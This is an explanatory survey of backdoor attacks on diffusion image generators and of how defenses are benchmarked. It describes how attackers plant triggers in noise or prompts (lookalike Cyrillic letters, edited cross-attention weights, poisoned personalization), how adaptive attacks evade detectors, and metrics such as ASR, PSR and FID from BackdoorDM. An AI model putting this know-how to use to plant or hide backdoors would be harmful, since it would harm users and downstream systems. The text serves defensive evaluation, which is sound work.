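# Testing backdoor defenses for diffusion image generators: benchmarks, metrics and adaptive attacks

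## What is a backdoor in an image generator, and what must a defense do?

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it produces an output the attacker chose beforehand, called the target. Researchers first studied backdoors in classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. For example, a backdoored classifier might give the same label to every photograph with a small patch of color in the corner. In late 2022, researchers began to plant backdoors in diffusion models, the type of image generator that includes Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2.

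A generator outputs a whole picture, so an attacker has more options. A triggered model might return pornography to someone who asked for boats on a lake. *EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) made Stable Diffusion draw speed-limit signs for prompts that asked for stop signs. A developer who trained a traffic-sign recognizer on such pictures without checking them could pass the error on to cars. Backdoors also have legitimate uses. A model's owner can plant a harmless one as a watermark, and *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) proposed using the same method to make a model forget words connected with nudity or violence.

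### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model learns to make pictures by learning to clean them. During training, a program takes a real picture x_0 and mixes it with random noise ε, an array of the same shape whose entries are independent draws from a bell curve. In the notation of Truong and Le (2026), in *TooBad*, the spoiled picture is

x_t = a(t)x_0 + b(t)ε

The step number t runs from 0, the clean picture, to T, where almost only noise is left. The content schedule a(t) sets the picture's weight in the mixture at step t, and the noise schedule b(t) sets the noise's weight. In the standard design, the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), a(t) = √ᾱ_t and b(t) = √(1 − ᾱ_t), where ᾱ_t shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. When ᾱ_t is 0.36, for example, the picture has weight 0.6 and the noise has weight 0.8. Score-based models instead keep the picture's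 weight at 1 and add more and more noise.

A neural network then receives x_t and t and predicts ε. Training adjusts its weights θ to reduce the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖². A good estimate of the noise also gives a good estimate of the picture, because the equation can be solved for x_0: x_0 = (x_t − b(t)ε)/a(t).

To generate a new image, the program starts with pure noise, uses the network to predict which part of it is noise, removes a little of that, and repeats until a picture remains. The sampler is the rule that turns each prediction into the next, slightly cleaner image. The DDPM sampler takes every step, often a thousand of them, and mixes in a little fresh noise along the way. Denoising diffusion implicit models (DDIM) use the same trained network with a deterministic sampler that can skip steps, so taking every second step doubles the speed. The choice of sampler matters because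 a backdoor that works with one can fail with another.

The model described so far makes random pictures that resemble its training data. A text-to-image model must also follow a prompt. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) divides Stable Diffusion into three modules. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors c, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). An autoencoder converts full-size pictures to and from a smaller, compressed form. The denoising network works on the compressed form step by step and takes c as an extra input.

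The text enters the denoising network through cross-attention layers. Each location in the half-finished picture supplies a query Q. Each token supplies a key and a value, K = W_k c and V = W_v c, where W_k and W_v are matrices of learned weights. The layer computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where d is the length of a query vector. The product QKᵀ scores how well each location matches each token. The softmax turns the scores at each location into shares that add up to 1, and the location receives an average of the token values, weighted by those shares. If one lays out a single token's shares over the whole picture, the result is a cross-attention map. For the token "dog" it should be brightest where the dog is taking shape.

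### Triggers in the noise

A noise-space backdoor needs one more term in the forward equation. The attacker puts the target y where the real picture was and adds the trigger δ:

x_t = a(t)y + b(t)ε + c(t)δ

The trigger schedule c(t) starts at zero, when only the target is present, and grows as the target fades. By the last step, only noise containing the trigger remains. A network trained on these mixtures also learns to turn triggered noise back into the target. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that attackers use the altered equation on only a small part of the training data and the normal one on the rest, so plain noise still produces ordinary pictures.

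The first two attacks of this kind appeared within months of each other. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) introduced one of them, BadDiffusion. In one demonstration, a face generator drew normal faces from plain noise, but drew one particular cat whenever the noise contained a pair of eyeglasses. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures, altering 5% of the training examples (a 5% poison rate) was enough for the attack to work in most of the paper's set-ups. The trigger term in BadDiffusion's training equation is a whole training picture with the eyeglasses stamped on it, but the eyeglasses alone are enough to activate the backdoor at generation time.

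*TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) either blended an entire image, such as Hello Kitty, into the noise or placed a small white square on it. Its targets included single images and whole classes of images. When the target class came from outside the training data, the attack succeeded more than 98% of the time. The attacker must run a special sampling procedure to activate the backdoor, which limits where it could do harm.

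Chou, Chen and Ho (2023) removed that requirement in *VillanDiffusion*. They found that BadDiffusion fails with DDIM and other deterministic samplers because these give half as much weight to the direction the network supplies at each step. The part of that direction that steers toward the target therefore has to be twice as large. VillanDiffusion sets the size of that part to suit the sampler during training. It also covers score-based models and text triggers.

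Apart from that correction, the attacks differ mostly in their schedules, which *Diff-Cleanse* (2024) writes as settings of a single formula:

| Attack | Target, a(t) | Noise, b(t) | Trigger, c(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion; VillanDiffusion on DDPM | √ᾱ_t | √(1 − ᾱ_t) | 1 − √ᾱ_t |
| TrojDiff, with blending factor γ between 0 and 1 | √ᾱ_t | γ√(1 − ᾱ_t) | (1 − γ)√(1 − ᾱ_t) |
| VillanDiffusion on score-based models | 1 | grows with t | equal to b(t) |

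At the step where ᾱ_t is 0.36, BadDiffusion mixes target, noise and trigger at weights 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4. TrojDiff with γ = 0.5 uses 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. Both attacks therefore shift the center of the noise, but only TrojDiff also reduces its strength.

### Triggers in the prompt

Most people who use an image generator type a prompt and never touch the starting noise. Attackers have found several places between the prompt and the picture to put a text-trigger backdoor.

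Struppek and colleagues changed only the text encoder, by fine-tuning a copy of it. If a prompt contains a Cyrillic "o" in place of the Latin one, which looks the same on screen, the altered encoder produces the vectors of a different prompt. Clean prompts keep their old vectors. Planting one backdoor took less than two minutes.

BadT2I, an attack by Zhai and colleagues, fine-tunes the denoising network rather than the encoder. The trigger can make the model add a patch to the picture, replace one object with another (such as a dog with a cat) or apply a style. The attack needed as few as 2,000 training iterations, and a second term in the training objective kept the network close to a clean copy on ordinary prompts.

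Attackers can use personalization methods to plant a backdoor with only a handful of photographs. These methods, which include Textual Inversion and DreamBooth, normally teach a generator a new concept, such as the user's dog. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, paired the photographs with the wrong words, so that "beautiful car" produced a particular Chow Chow. Textual Inversion adds a new token for the phrase and leaves the rest of the vocabulary intact. DreamBooth retrains the denoising network on existing tokens, and the word "car" alone may then produce the dog, according to Truong, Dang and Le (2024) in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*.

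EvilEdit requires no training or training data. Wang and colleagues solved directly for new cross-attention matrices W_k and W_v that give the trigger ("beautiful cat") nearly the same keys and values as the target ("gun"). The edit alters 2.2% of the model's parameters and takes about a second. The attack in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) also alters the cross-attention layers, but its trigger is a meaning that a user could express in many ways, so a filter could not rely on finding a fixed word or character.

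The backdoor's location affects which defenses work. Replacing a suspect text encoder with the official one would remove the backdoor of Struppek and colleagues, who altered only the encoder. BadT2I and EvilEdit leave the encoder unchanged, so replacing it would not remove their backdoors, and comparing its vectors with those of a clean encoder would not reveal them.

### Who attacks, and what the user can check

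A threat model is a set of assumptions about what each side knows and can do. In the usual one, a stranger publishes a backdoored model and a user downloads it from a site such as Hugging Face, because training a large generator from scratch costs more than most people can pay. The attacker may rely on users misreading the address. Wang and colleagues give the example of "runwaym1", which ends in the digit one, in place of the real publisher "runwayml". In a variant, the victim pays an outside firm to train the model, and the firm plants the backdoor.

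The attacker controls the training data, the training objective and the final weights, but does not know which prompts the user will type. The attacker has two competing goals. The backdoored model must reliably produce the target when the trigger appears, and it must keep its utility, meaning that it handles inputs without a trigger about as well as a clean model would. Truong and colleagues also describe a weaker attacker who can only add altered pictures with false labels to a training set and has no control over the training itself.

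Assumptions about how users check a downloaded model have changed. In Chou and colleagues' 2022 scenario, the user only measures image quality and accepts the model if the score is as good as advertised. A well-made backdoor passes this check by design. Truong and Le instead assume that the user runs detection and removal tools on the model, and they designed their attack to evade those tools. Such a user can read every weight and generate as many images as the budget allows, but doesn't know whether the model has a trigger. In the noise-space setting of the defense paper *TERD* (2024), the defender knows neither the trigger nor the target.

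Backdoors also differ in how the trigger reaches the model. An ordinary user of a model with a noise-space backdoor draws fresh random noise each time, and that noise will practically never contain a trigger such as a pair of eyeglasses, so someone has to be able to feed the model a prepared input. That could happen in inpainting, where the model repairs a damaged picture that may come from a third party, and BadDiffusion does work there. Text triggers look like the more practical threat because they are easier to deliver. Struppek and colleagues imagine a malicious tool that offers to improve prompts and secretly swaps a letter, and if the trigger is a phrase like "beautiful car", victims may type it themselves.

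### The four jobs of a defense

"Defense" can mean any of four things:

1. Flag an input. While the model is in use, the defense decides whether a given prompt or noise sample carries a trigger, and blocks it if so.
2. Flag a model. Before anyone uses the model, the defense decides whether it contains a backdoor.
3. Recover the trigger. The defense searches for the unknown pattern by optimization on the suspect model, a procedure known as trigger inversion.
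4. Remove the backdoor. The defense changes the weights so that the trigger stops working and ordinary prompts still do.

Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others. An input filter leaves the backdoor in the model, so anyone who copies the model without the filter gets the backdoor too. Detecting a backdoored model protects users who then discard it, but leaves them without a model to use. Recovering the trigger is the hardest task without prior knowledge of the attack, but it helps with all the others, because a defender who knows the trigger can block inputs that contain it and retrain the model to ignore it.

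Further training on clean pictures can fail to remove a backdoor. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of their edited models for 1,500 steps, and the attack still succeeded up to 90% of the time.

Some defenses fall slightly outside the list because they disrupt the trigger without checking whether it is there, for example by making small changes to every prompt before it reaches the model. They still work at the input level, rather than at the model level, where defenses judge or repair the weights. But they make no detection decision to score, so researchers can only measure how often the target still appears and how much the defense degrades ordinary images.

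### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a website runs a backdoored generator and receives 10,000 prompts in a day, of which 100 carry the trigger. Without any defense, 95 of those 100 produce the target. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs whose output shows the target, is 95%.

The website now installs a detector. It flags 90 of the 100 triggered prompts, a true positive rate (TPR) of 90%, and 495 of the 9,900 clean prompts, a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%. Even with these rates, only 90 of its 585 alarms are correct, about 15%. That share falls further as triggers become rarer, and the TPR alone doesn't reflect this. For a defense that judges whole models, the TPR is the share of backdoored models it flags, and the FPR is the share of clean models it wrongly flags.

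Then the attacker finds out how the detector works and trains a new backdoor whose triggered prompts the detector usually classifies as clean. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defense it must get past. The ASR without the detector falls from 95% to 90%, while the TPR falls from 90% to 20%. At least 70 of the 100 triggered prompts now get past the detector and produce the target, compared with at most 10 under the old attack.

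A defense can become less effective within months. Chou and colleagues discovered by accident that the BadDiffusion attack stops working if the program clips its estimate of the finished picture to the legal range of pixel values at every denoising step, which hardly affects ordinary pictures. They cautioned that this defense would probably not withstand adaptive attacks. Half a year later, they reported that clipping was less effective against their new attack, VillanDiffusion, even though they had designed it to cover more models and samplers, not to beat clipping. An attack designed to beat clipping would presumably do better still.

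### Why defenses for classifiers do not carry over

Work on backdoor defenses began several years earlier for classifiers than for image generators, but many of the classifier tools are hard to reuse because they depend on a short list of possible targets. A classifier for CIFAR-10, for example, has ten labels. A common defense runs ten searches, one per label, for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign that label to every picture. If nine of the labels need large patterns and the tenth needs only a tiny patch, the patch is probably a trigger.

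A generator has no list of labels that a defender could try one by one as the attacker's target. A color picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so the attacker could have picked any of 2^24,576 different pictures. The target may not even be a fixed picture, since a backdoor can also impose a style or replace one object with another. The defender therefore doesn't know what output to aim for when searching for the trigger. Each attempt also takes more computation, because a diffusion model may need a thousand passes through the network to produce an output, while a classifier needs only one.

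Chou and colleagues tried Adversarial Neuron Pruning, a defense borrowed from work on classifiers. It relies on the idea that perturbing a backdoored classifier's weights in the right way will make it give the target label for every input. They perturbed the weights of BadDiffusion models and checked whether the target picture emerged. Sometimes it did, but the method was very unstable. Raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0002 was enough to make the error explode. They could measure that error only because they had the true target to compare with. A user who had downloaded a suspicious model would not have the target, so they couldn't tell which settings worked.

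Attack success is also harder to measure for image generators than for classifiers. A classifier's output either is the target label or it isn't, so successes are easy to count. For text-to-image models, Struppek and colleagues found that a plain success rate does not describe a backdoor's effect well, because the effect is partly a matter of quality. A person or another model has to judge whether the target is in the picture.

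## How is a backdoor's success measured when its target is an image, a style or a concept?

A backdoor in an image generator can partly succeed. If the attacker wants the generator to draw cats instead of dogs, a triggered prompt for three black dogs might return three black cats, one gray cat on a sofa, or something between a cat and a dog. Researchers must decide which of these count as successes before calculating a success rate, and the decision depends on the kind of target.

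*BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, a shared set of attacks, defenses and measurements for comparing methods under the same conditions. It sorts the targets in the literature into five types. The table pairs each type with the measurements that suit it.

| Target type | Example | Has the target appeared? | Has the rest of the prompt survived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed image | Eyeglasses in the noise produce one particular cat | Pixel error, structural similarity, ASR from a distance threshold | Does not apply, since the target fills the picture |
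| Image patch | A small logo appears in one corner | Pixel error inside the patch, ASR from a judge model | PSR |
| Added object | A prompt for a dog produces a dog and a cat | ASR from a classifier or judge model, target CLIP score | PSR, with the dog among the things to keep |
| Replaced object | A prompt for a dog produces a cat | ASR from a classifier or judge model, target CLIP score | PSR, leaving out the dog |
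| Added style | A prompt for a boat produces an oil painting of a boat | ASR from a judge model, target CLIP score | PSR |

### Fixed images: comparing pixels

A fixed target is the easiest case, because the evaluator can lay the generated picture x next to the target y and compare them. The mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared differences over all n numbers in the picture:

MSE(x, y) = (1/n) Σ (x_i − y_i)²

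An exact copy of the target has an MSE of 0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and every value is off by 0.1, the MSE is 0.01. Some programs store pixels on a scale from −1 to 1, which doubles every difference and quadruples the MSE. Figures from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same scale.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two pictures and averages the results. For one window, the formula is

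SSIM = [(2μ_x μ_y + C₁)(2σ_xy + C₂)] / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)]

Here μ is the average brightness in the window, σ² is the variance of the pixel values, σ_xy is the covariance between the two pictures, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The terms with μ compare brightness and the terms with σ compare patterns. Identical pictures score 1. Some papers instead use SSIM to compare a poisoned training picture with the clean original. A high value then means that the attacker hid the trigger well, but it doesn't show whether the attack worked.

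The ASR is the share of triggered outputs whose distance from the target falls within a limit set by the evaluator. Truong and Le report ASR, MSE and SSIM for TooBad, their attack with an optimized trigger, and for the older VillanDiffusion. Which attack is better sometimes depends on the metric. On CIFAR-10 with a 10% poison rate, TooBad had the higher ASR (99% against 96%) and the lower MSE (0.0023 against 0.0043), but VillanDiffusion had the higher SSIM (0.986 against 0.961). Truong and Le nevertheless write that TooBad did better on every metric.

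Attacks with similar success rates can have very different average errors. TooBad had an ASR of 68% on a DDPM model at a 0.2% poison rate, and 69% on a score-based model at a 25% poison rate. The MSE was 0.033 for the DDPM model and 0.392 for the score-based model, about twelve times as high. Since the success rates are almost the same, the score-based model's failed pictures were probably much further from the target.

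MSE and SSIM can make a failed attack look nearly successful. In Truong and Le's TooBad paper, VillanDiffusion failed at poison rates below 5%, and its triggered outputs were black images with stray artifacts. These images had abnormally low MSE and high SSIM, and the paper prints an X in place of their scores.

For example, suppose that 80% of a target image is black background and the other 20% is a hat with a uniform brightness of 0.5. A completely black picture matches the background and is off by 0.5 on the hat, so its MSE is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Its SSIM is about 0.8, because every all-black window counts as a perfect match. A picture that shows the hat but is too bright by 0.25 at every pixel has an MSE of 0.0625. Its SSIM is only about 0.2, because the brightness terms are close to zero all over the background. The black picture scores better on both metrics, although anyone would recognize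 the target only in the other one.

The problem was visible in Truong and Le's ASR, which was between 0% and 3% for the same VillanDiffusion models, so their matching rule must have rejected the black images. MSE could also mislead in a test of defenses if a removal method breaks the model so that every triggered input produces a black image. The low MSE would then wrongly suggest that the backdoor had survived.

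### Objects and styles: classifiers and CLIP

Pixel comparison does not work for a target like "a cat" because many different pictures show a cat. A simple alternative is to run an image classifier on the triggered outputs and count how often it returns the target's label. This takes little compute, and a given classifier always assigns the same label to the same image.

A classifier can only assign labels from a fixed list, usually one per picture. A classifier trained on the thousand categories of ImageNet, a standard photo collection, has separate labels for several kinds of cat and another for the seashore. It might label a picture of three cats on a beach "seashore", and the evaluator would record a failed attack. Most classifiers have no labels for artistic styles.

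CLIP, a model from OpenAI, allows a more flexible comparison. It has one encoder for pictures and one for text, and its training gives a picture and a matching caption similar vectors. The CLIP score of a picture x and a text p is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

CLIP(x, p) = E_I(x) · E_T(p) / (‖E_I(x)‖ ‖E_T(p)‖)

The target CLIP score compares triggered pictures with text describing the attacker's target, such as "three black cats on a beach". The benign CLIP score compares pictures from clean prompts with those same prompts, so it measures utility. Both work for any object or style that words can describe.

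Each score is a single number for the whole picture, so it doesn't show which parts of the target text the picture matches. A picture of three black dogs on a beach could score about the same as one of a single black cat in a garden, even though the first matches most of the target text and the second matches the part that matters to the attacker. Cosine similarity also has no natural threshold for success, so anyone who wants a success rate has to choose one.

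### Asking a judge model about each detail

Lin and colleagues propose a single evaluation method that uses a multimodal large language model, a chatbot-style model that accepts pictures as well as text, as a judge. The model looks at a picture and answers yes/no questions about the target and the other things requested in the prompt. Their experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Take the prompt "three black dogs on a beach" and a backdoor that should turn "dog" into "cat". For a triggered picture, suitable questions would be:

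1. Does the picture show cats in place of dogs?
2. Are there three animals?
3. Are the animals black?
4. Is the setting a beach?

The first question gives the ASR. The other three give the preservation success rate (PSR), the share of the prompt's other content that survives in a triggered image. Suppose that the model produces four triggered pictures:

| Triggered picture | Cats? | Three? | Black? | Beach? |
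|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three black cats on a beach | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| One gray cat on a sofa | yes | no | no | no |
| Two black cats on a beach | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Three black dogs on a beach | no | yes | yes | yes |

Three of the four pictures show the target, so the ASR is 75%. Eight of the twelve answers about other details are yes, so the PSR is 67%.

Clean accuracy (ACC) uses the same prompt without the trigger. The judge now checks for dogs instead of cats, along with the number, the color and the beach. If four clean pictures get fifteen yes answers out of sixteen, the ACC is 94%.

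The wording of the questions affects the result. A picture with two cats and one dog would count as a success under "Is there a cat?" but as a failure under "Are there cats and no dogs?". The first wording is right for a backdoor that adds an object, and the second is closer to what the attacker wants when the backdoor replaces one object with another.

### Why a single score misleads

AlphaNeural hosts a copy of the benchmark's model card, which lists the percentages from GPT-4o's answers. Five of the attacks replace one object with another. The table gives their scores on versions 1.5 and 2.0 of Stable Diffusion:

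| Attack | ASR, v1.5 | PSR, v1.5 | ACC, v1.5 | ASR, v2.0 | PSR, v2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 96.80 | 5.50 | 83.41 | 83.70 | 8.53 |
| Textual Inversion | 88.70 | 30.34 | 84.27 | 67.70 | 67.09 |
| EvilEdit | 61.10 | 85.25 | 83.01 | 52.60 | 76.60 |
| DreamBooth | 51.30 | 60.22 | 70.87 | 4.40 | 63.93 |
| BadT2I, object version | 40.30 | 82.19 | 83.94 | 8.30 | 91.96 |

Rickrolling is by far the best attack by ASR alone, but it almost never preserves the rest of the prompt, because its altered text encoder replaces the whole prompt rather than just one word. A user who asks for three black dogs on a beach gets a cat, without the number, the color or the beach, and would notice at once that something was wrong. A second version of Rickrolling, which changes only an attribute such as the style, has an ASR of 96.30% and a PSR of 65.92% on version 1.5.

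EvilEdit succeeds less often than Rickrolling, but its triggered pictures otherwise look much like what the user asked for. An attacker who wants to get mislabeled road signs into a training set unnoticed would probably prefer EvilEdit.

PSR alone misleads in the opposite direction, because an attack that does nothing preserves everything. BadT2I has the highest PSR in the table, 91.96% on version 2.0, where the target appeared in only 8.3% of the triggered pictures. Failed pictures raise every attack's PSR in this way. If every prompt contributes the same number of details, the overall PSR can be used to calculate a minimum PSR for the successful pictures. For EvilEdit on version 1.5, 38.9% of the triggered pictures lack the target. Even if those pictures preserved every detail, the successful ones would have to preserve (85.25 − 38.9)/61.1, or about 76%, of theirs to reach the reported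 average. For BadT2I on version 2.0, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 3%, so its PSR is almost no guide to how well details were preserved when the backdoor worked. Evaluators could avoid this problem by also reporting the PSR of the successful pictures alone.

The list gives the same ASR and PSR, 67.70% and 67.09%, for Textual Inversion on version 2.0 and for the patch version of BadT2I, a different attack with a different kind of target. This could be a copying error, so the apparent jump in Textual Inversion's PSR from 30% to 67% deserves little weight.

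Published success rates for the same attack can also differ widely. GPT-4o found EvilEdit's target in 61.1% of triggered pictures on version 1.5, while Wang, Guo and colleagues, who created EvilEdit, reported success rates of up to 100%. Their figure is a best case, with triggers and targets they chose themselves, so it does not contradict the benchmark's. But tests of a defense have to use the same triggers, targets and judge before and after it is applied, because otherwise a defense that did nothing could appear to work.

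Success rates for different target types are even less comparable. *Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared VillanDiffusion with other attacks at redirecting one concept to another, for example from sunglasses to a sandwich. Human judges gave VillanDiffusion an ASR of 0% throughout, whereas Truong and Le measured 96% for it with a fixed image as the target.

### Measuring what happens without a trigger

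ACC and the benign CLIP score measure utility by checking whether clean pictures match their prompts. Most of the attacks the benchmark lists score between 71% and 87% ACC on version 1.5. BiBadDiff scores 19.48%, so anyone who tried a few ordinary prompts would see that the model was faulty. The other scores should be compared with an unaltered model's score from the same judge, because unaltered models also miss some details.

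The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far a large set of generated pictures is from a set of real ones. A program passes both sets through Inception, an older image classifier, and records the network's internal features for each picture. It then summarizes each set by the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of those features and computes

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

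where r stands for real, g for generated, and Tr for the sum of the diagonal entries. With only one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the real pictures have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the generated ones have 3 and 1.5, the FID is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Lower is better.

FID suits models that generate images without a prompt. For text-to-image models it can miss serious damage, because it doesn't measure whether an image matches its prompt. Wang, Zhang and colleagues let eight attackers alter the same copy of Stable Diffusion one after another, planting up to 500 pairs of source and target concepts. With an attack called BAGM and captions based on ImageNet labels, the share of clean images that people accepted as correct fell from 97.8% to 28.3%, while FID rose only from 19.5 to 24.8.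 The images still looked like photographs, but most showed the wrong thing. EvilEdit reduced that share to a similar level, 22.4%, but raised FID to 80.9.

LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares two individual pictures. A pretrained network processes both, and a program computes a weighted sum of the squared differences between their internal features at several layers:

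LPIPS(x, x′) = Σ_l (1/(H_l W_l)) Σ_{h,w} ‖w_l ⊙ (φ_l(x)_{hw} − φ_l(x′)_{hw})‖²

φ_l(x)_{hw} is the list of features at position (h, w) in layer l, H_l and W_l are that layer's height and width, and the weights w_l come from human judgments of which pictures look alike. To measure utility, an evaluator gives a clean model and the backdoored model the same prompt and the same starting noise. A small distance means that the attack hardly changed the model's ordinary behavior. A large distance is harder to interpret, because the second picture may be different from the first and just as good.

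Utility and attack success should be reported together, since an attacker can usually improve one at the expense of the other. Truong and Le therefore give both the FID and the MSE of each model when they compare attacks. Defenses should also be evaluated on both utility and attack success, because a method that reduces the ASR to zero by ruining the generator doesn't solve the user's problem.

### How far can automatic judges be trusted?

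A judge model can evaluate patches, objects and styles with one procedure. Unlike a CLIP score, it can also distinguish a missing cat from a missing beach. However, it may miscount animals, overlook a small patch or answer yes too often, and these mistakes carry over into the results.

Such errors matter most when the true success rate is low, which is exactly the situation after a good defense. Let A be the true ASR, s the share of real targets that the judge recognizes, and f the share of target-free pictures in which it wrongly reports a target. The measured rate is then

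m = sA + f(1 − A)

With s = 95% and f = 5%, a backdoor that never works still has a measured ASR of 5%, and one that works 2% of the time has a measured ASR of 6.8%. An evaluator who knows s and f can calculate the true rate from the measured rate m, using A = (m − f)/(s − f). Evaluators can easily estimate f by running the judge on pictures from a clean model. Without that estimate, it is hard to tell whether the 8.3% for BadT2I on version 2.0 reflects a weak backdoor or none.

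GPT-4o is also a closed model, so if OpenAI changes or withdraws it, nobody can repeat the original measurement exactly. The benchmark's files include logs of GPT-4o's evaluations for each method, according to the AlphaNeural copy of the model card. Other researchers can check these logged answers by hand, but to compare a new attack or defense with the earlier ones, they would need the same version of GPT-4o or would have to re-evaluate every method with a new judge.

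The best check on any automatic score is a comparison with human judgments, which *Awakening the Hydra* provides for CLIP. Wang, Zhang and colleagues counted a picture as correct if its CLIP score exceeded the 25th percentile of the scores of clean pictures. They also had people judge 100 pictures per model. For attack success on prompts from LAION, a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web, the CLIP-based and human results differed by at most 8.4 points.

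In other cases, people and the CLIP threshold differed a great deal. On prompts from COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, people accepted 77.2% of the clean pictures from the BAGM model with 500 planted pairs, while the CLIP threshold accepted 34.2%. For the Rickrolling model, the figures were 81.7% and 75.0%. The two models were therefore only 4.5 points apart when people judged them, but 41 points apart under CLIP. CLIP's errors also went the other way. On ImageNet with 250 pairs, it gave BAGM an ASR of 79.2%, while people gave it 59.4%.

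Only one person judged each picture, so this comparison can't show how often two people would have disagreed. With 100 pictures, chance alone can move a rate near 77% by about eight points in either direction, which is far too little to explain the 43-point gap. If the threshold were the 25th percentile of the clean model's own scores, that model would pass 75% of the time. It passes about 95% of the time in the paper, so the percentile must come from some other set of pictures. EvilEdit's scores are identical to the last digit on all three datasets, so they cannot count as three separate tests.

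The study still shows that an automatic score can agree with human judgments on one dataset but not on another. It did not test a language-model judge, which may do better or worse than a CLIP threshold. *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) also adds a human evaluation to support its reported ASR of over 90%. For a defense test, the most useful human check would cover images from before and after the defense, because the defense may alter them in ways that affect the automatic judge's accuracy.

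### Backdoors that only change proportions

Every ASR described so far is calculated by deciding, one picture at a time, whether the backdoor worked. A single picture isn't enough to decide this if the attacker wants to shift a distribution. Suppose a model asked for "a portrait of a doctor" generates men 60% of the time, and a trigger raises the share to 90%. No single portrait of a male doctor is evidence of a backdoor, since the model often generates one without the trigger. Counting men among the triggered pictures would give an "ASR" of 90%, although the trigger accounts for only 30 percentage points of it.

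The evaluator has to generate many pictures with the trigger and many without it, sort both sets into categories and compare the shares. One common measure is the total variation distance,

D = ½ Σ_k |p_k − q_k|

where p_k and q_k are the shares of category k with and without the trigger. In the example, D is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. A comparison with a clean model is useful too, because the attacker may have shifted the untriggered pictures as well.

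Small samples make this measure unreliable. If an unaltered model has a 60% chance of showing a man in each portrait, two batches of ten portraits will differ by about 17 points on average. With a thousand portraits per batch, the average difference falls below two points. A backdoor that raised the share from 60% to 65% could not be distinguished from chance variation with 100 portraits per batch, because the standard error of the difference is almost seven points. The evaluator would also have to test many prompts, since the bias might affect portraits of doctors but not those of teachers.

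Errors by the judge model can distort the measured shift. If the model mislabels 10% of the men and 10% of the women, a true shift of 30 points is measured as 24. If the trigger also changes the lighting or the style, the model may mislabel triggered pictures more often than clean ones, and part of the measured shift could then come from these errors.

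## What did the BackdoorDM benchmark test, and what did it find?

BackdoorDM tests nine attacks and four defenses under the same conditions. Lin and colleagues created it to allow fair comparisons, because attack and defense papers had used different models, triggers and metrics. They released it in February 2025, revised it in July and presented it at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

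The defense results are mostly discouraging. Of the four defenses, TERD made no mistakes in its test, but Lin and colleagues call the performance of the other three limited. Some scores for T2IShield, one of those three, are so strange that they may not measure the defense at all.

### The attacks, models and data

Four of the nine attacks put their trigger in the noise: BadDiffusion, TrojDiff, VillanDiffusion and InviBackdoor, which optimizes its trigger to be hard to see. The other five target text-to-image models: Rickrolling, BadT2I, EvilEdit, the personalization attack of Huang and colleagues, and BiBadDiff, which poisons only the training data. The benchmark scores versions of an attack separately, such as the patch, object and style versions of BadT2I.

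Lin and colleagues describe the attacks with a single training objective, adjusting three weights (α, β and γ) to fit each one. The objective covers methods that look unrelated in their original papers. Such weights usually express a trade-off, so putting more weight on learning the backdoor and less on preserving normal behavior should raise the attack success rate (ASR) and reduce utility. The attacks can still differ in strength because each has its own trigger, training schedule and amount of poisoned data, and any of these can affect how hard the backdoor is to remove.

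The noise-space attacks use small generators that take no prompt. Most of the tests use CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 pictures in ten categories, and some use CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity faces that Lin and colleagues shrank to 256 by 256 pixels. The text-trigger attacks use Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0. The captioned pictures for these attacks are a version of CelebA-HQ with descriptions of the faces, 40,000 pictures from a part of LAION that an automatic scorer had rated as attractive, and 10,000 pictures from COCO.

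Older backdoor benchmarks such as BackdoorBench and TrojanZoo test classifiers, so they do not need BackdoorDM's five types of target or its judge model. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for language models, which pose a similar difficulty because their output is open-ended text. It cannot replace BackdoorDM, however, because an ordinary chatbot has no starting noise in which a defense could look for a trigger.

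### How the judge scores a picture

BackdoorDM relies mainly on GPT-4o to measure ASR, preservation success rate (PSR) and clean accuracy (ACC) for text-to-image models. To calculate ACC, GPT-4o breaks the prompt into parts. In the example that Lin and colleagues give it, "Three black dogs running on the beach" becomes four items: dog, three dogs, three black dogs, and beach. GPT-4o then checks whether the picture contains each item and reports the share that it finds.

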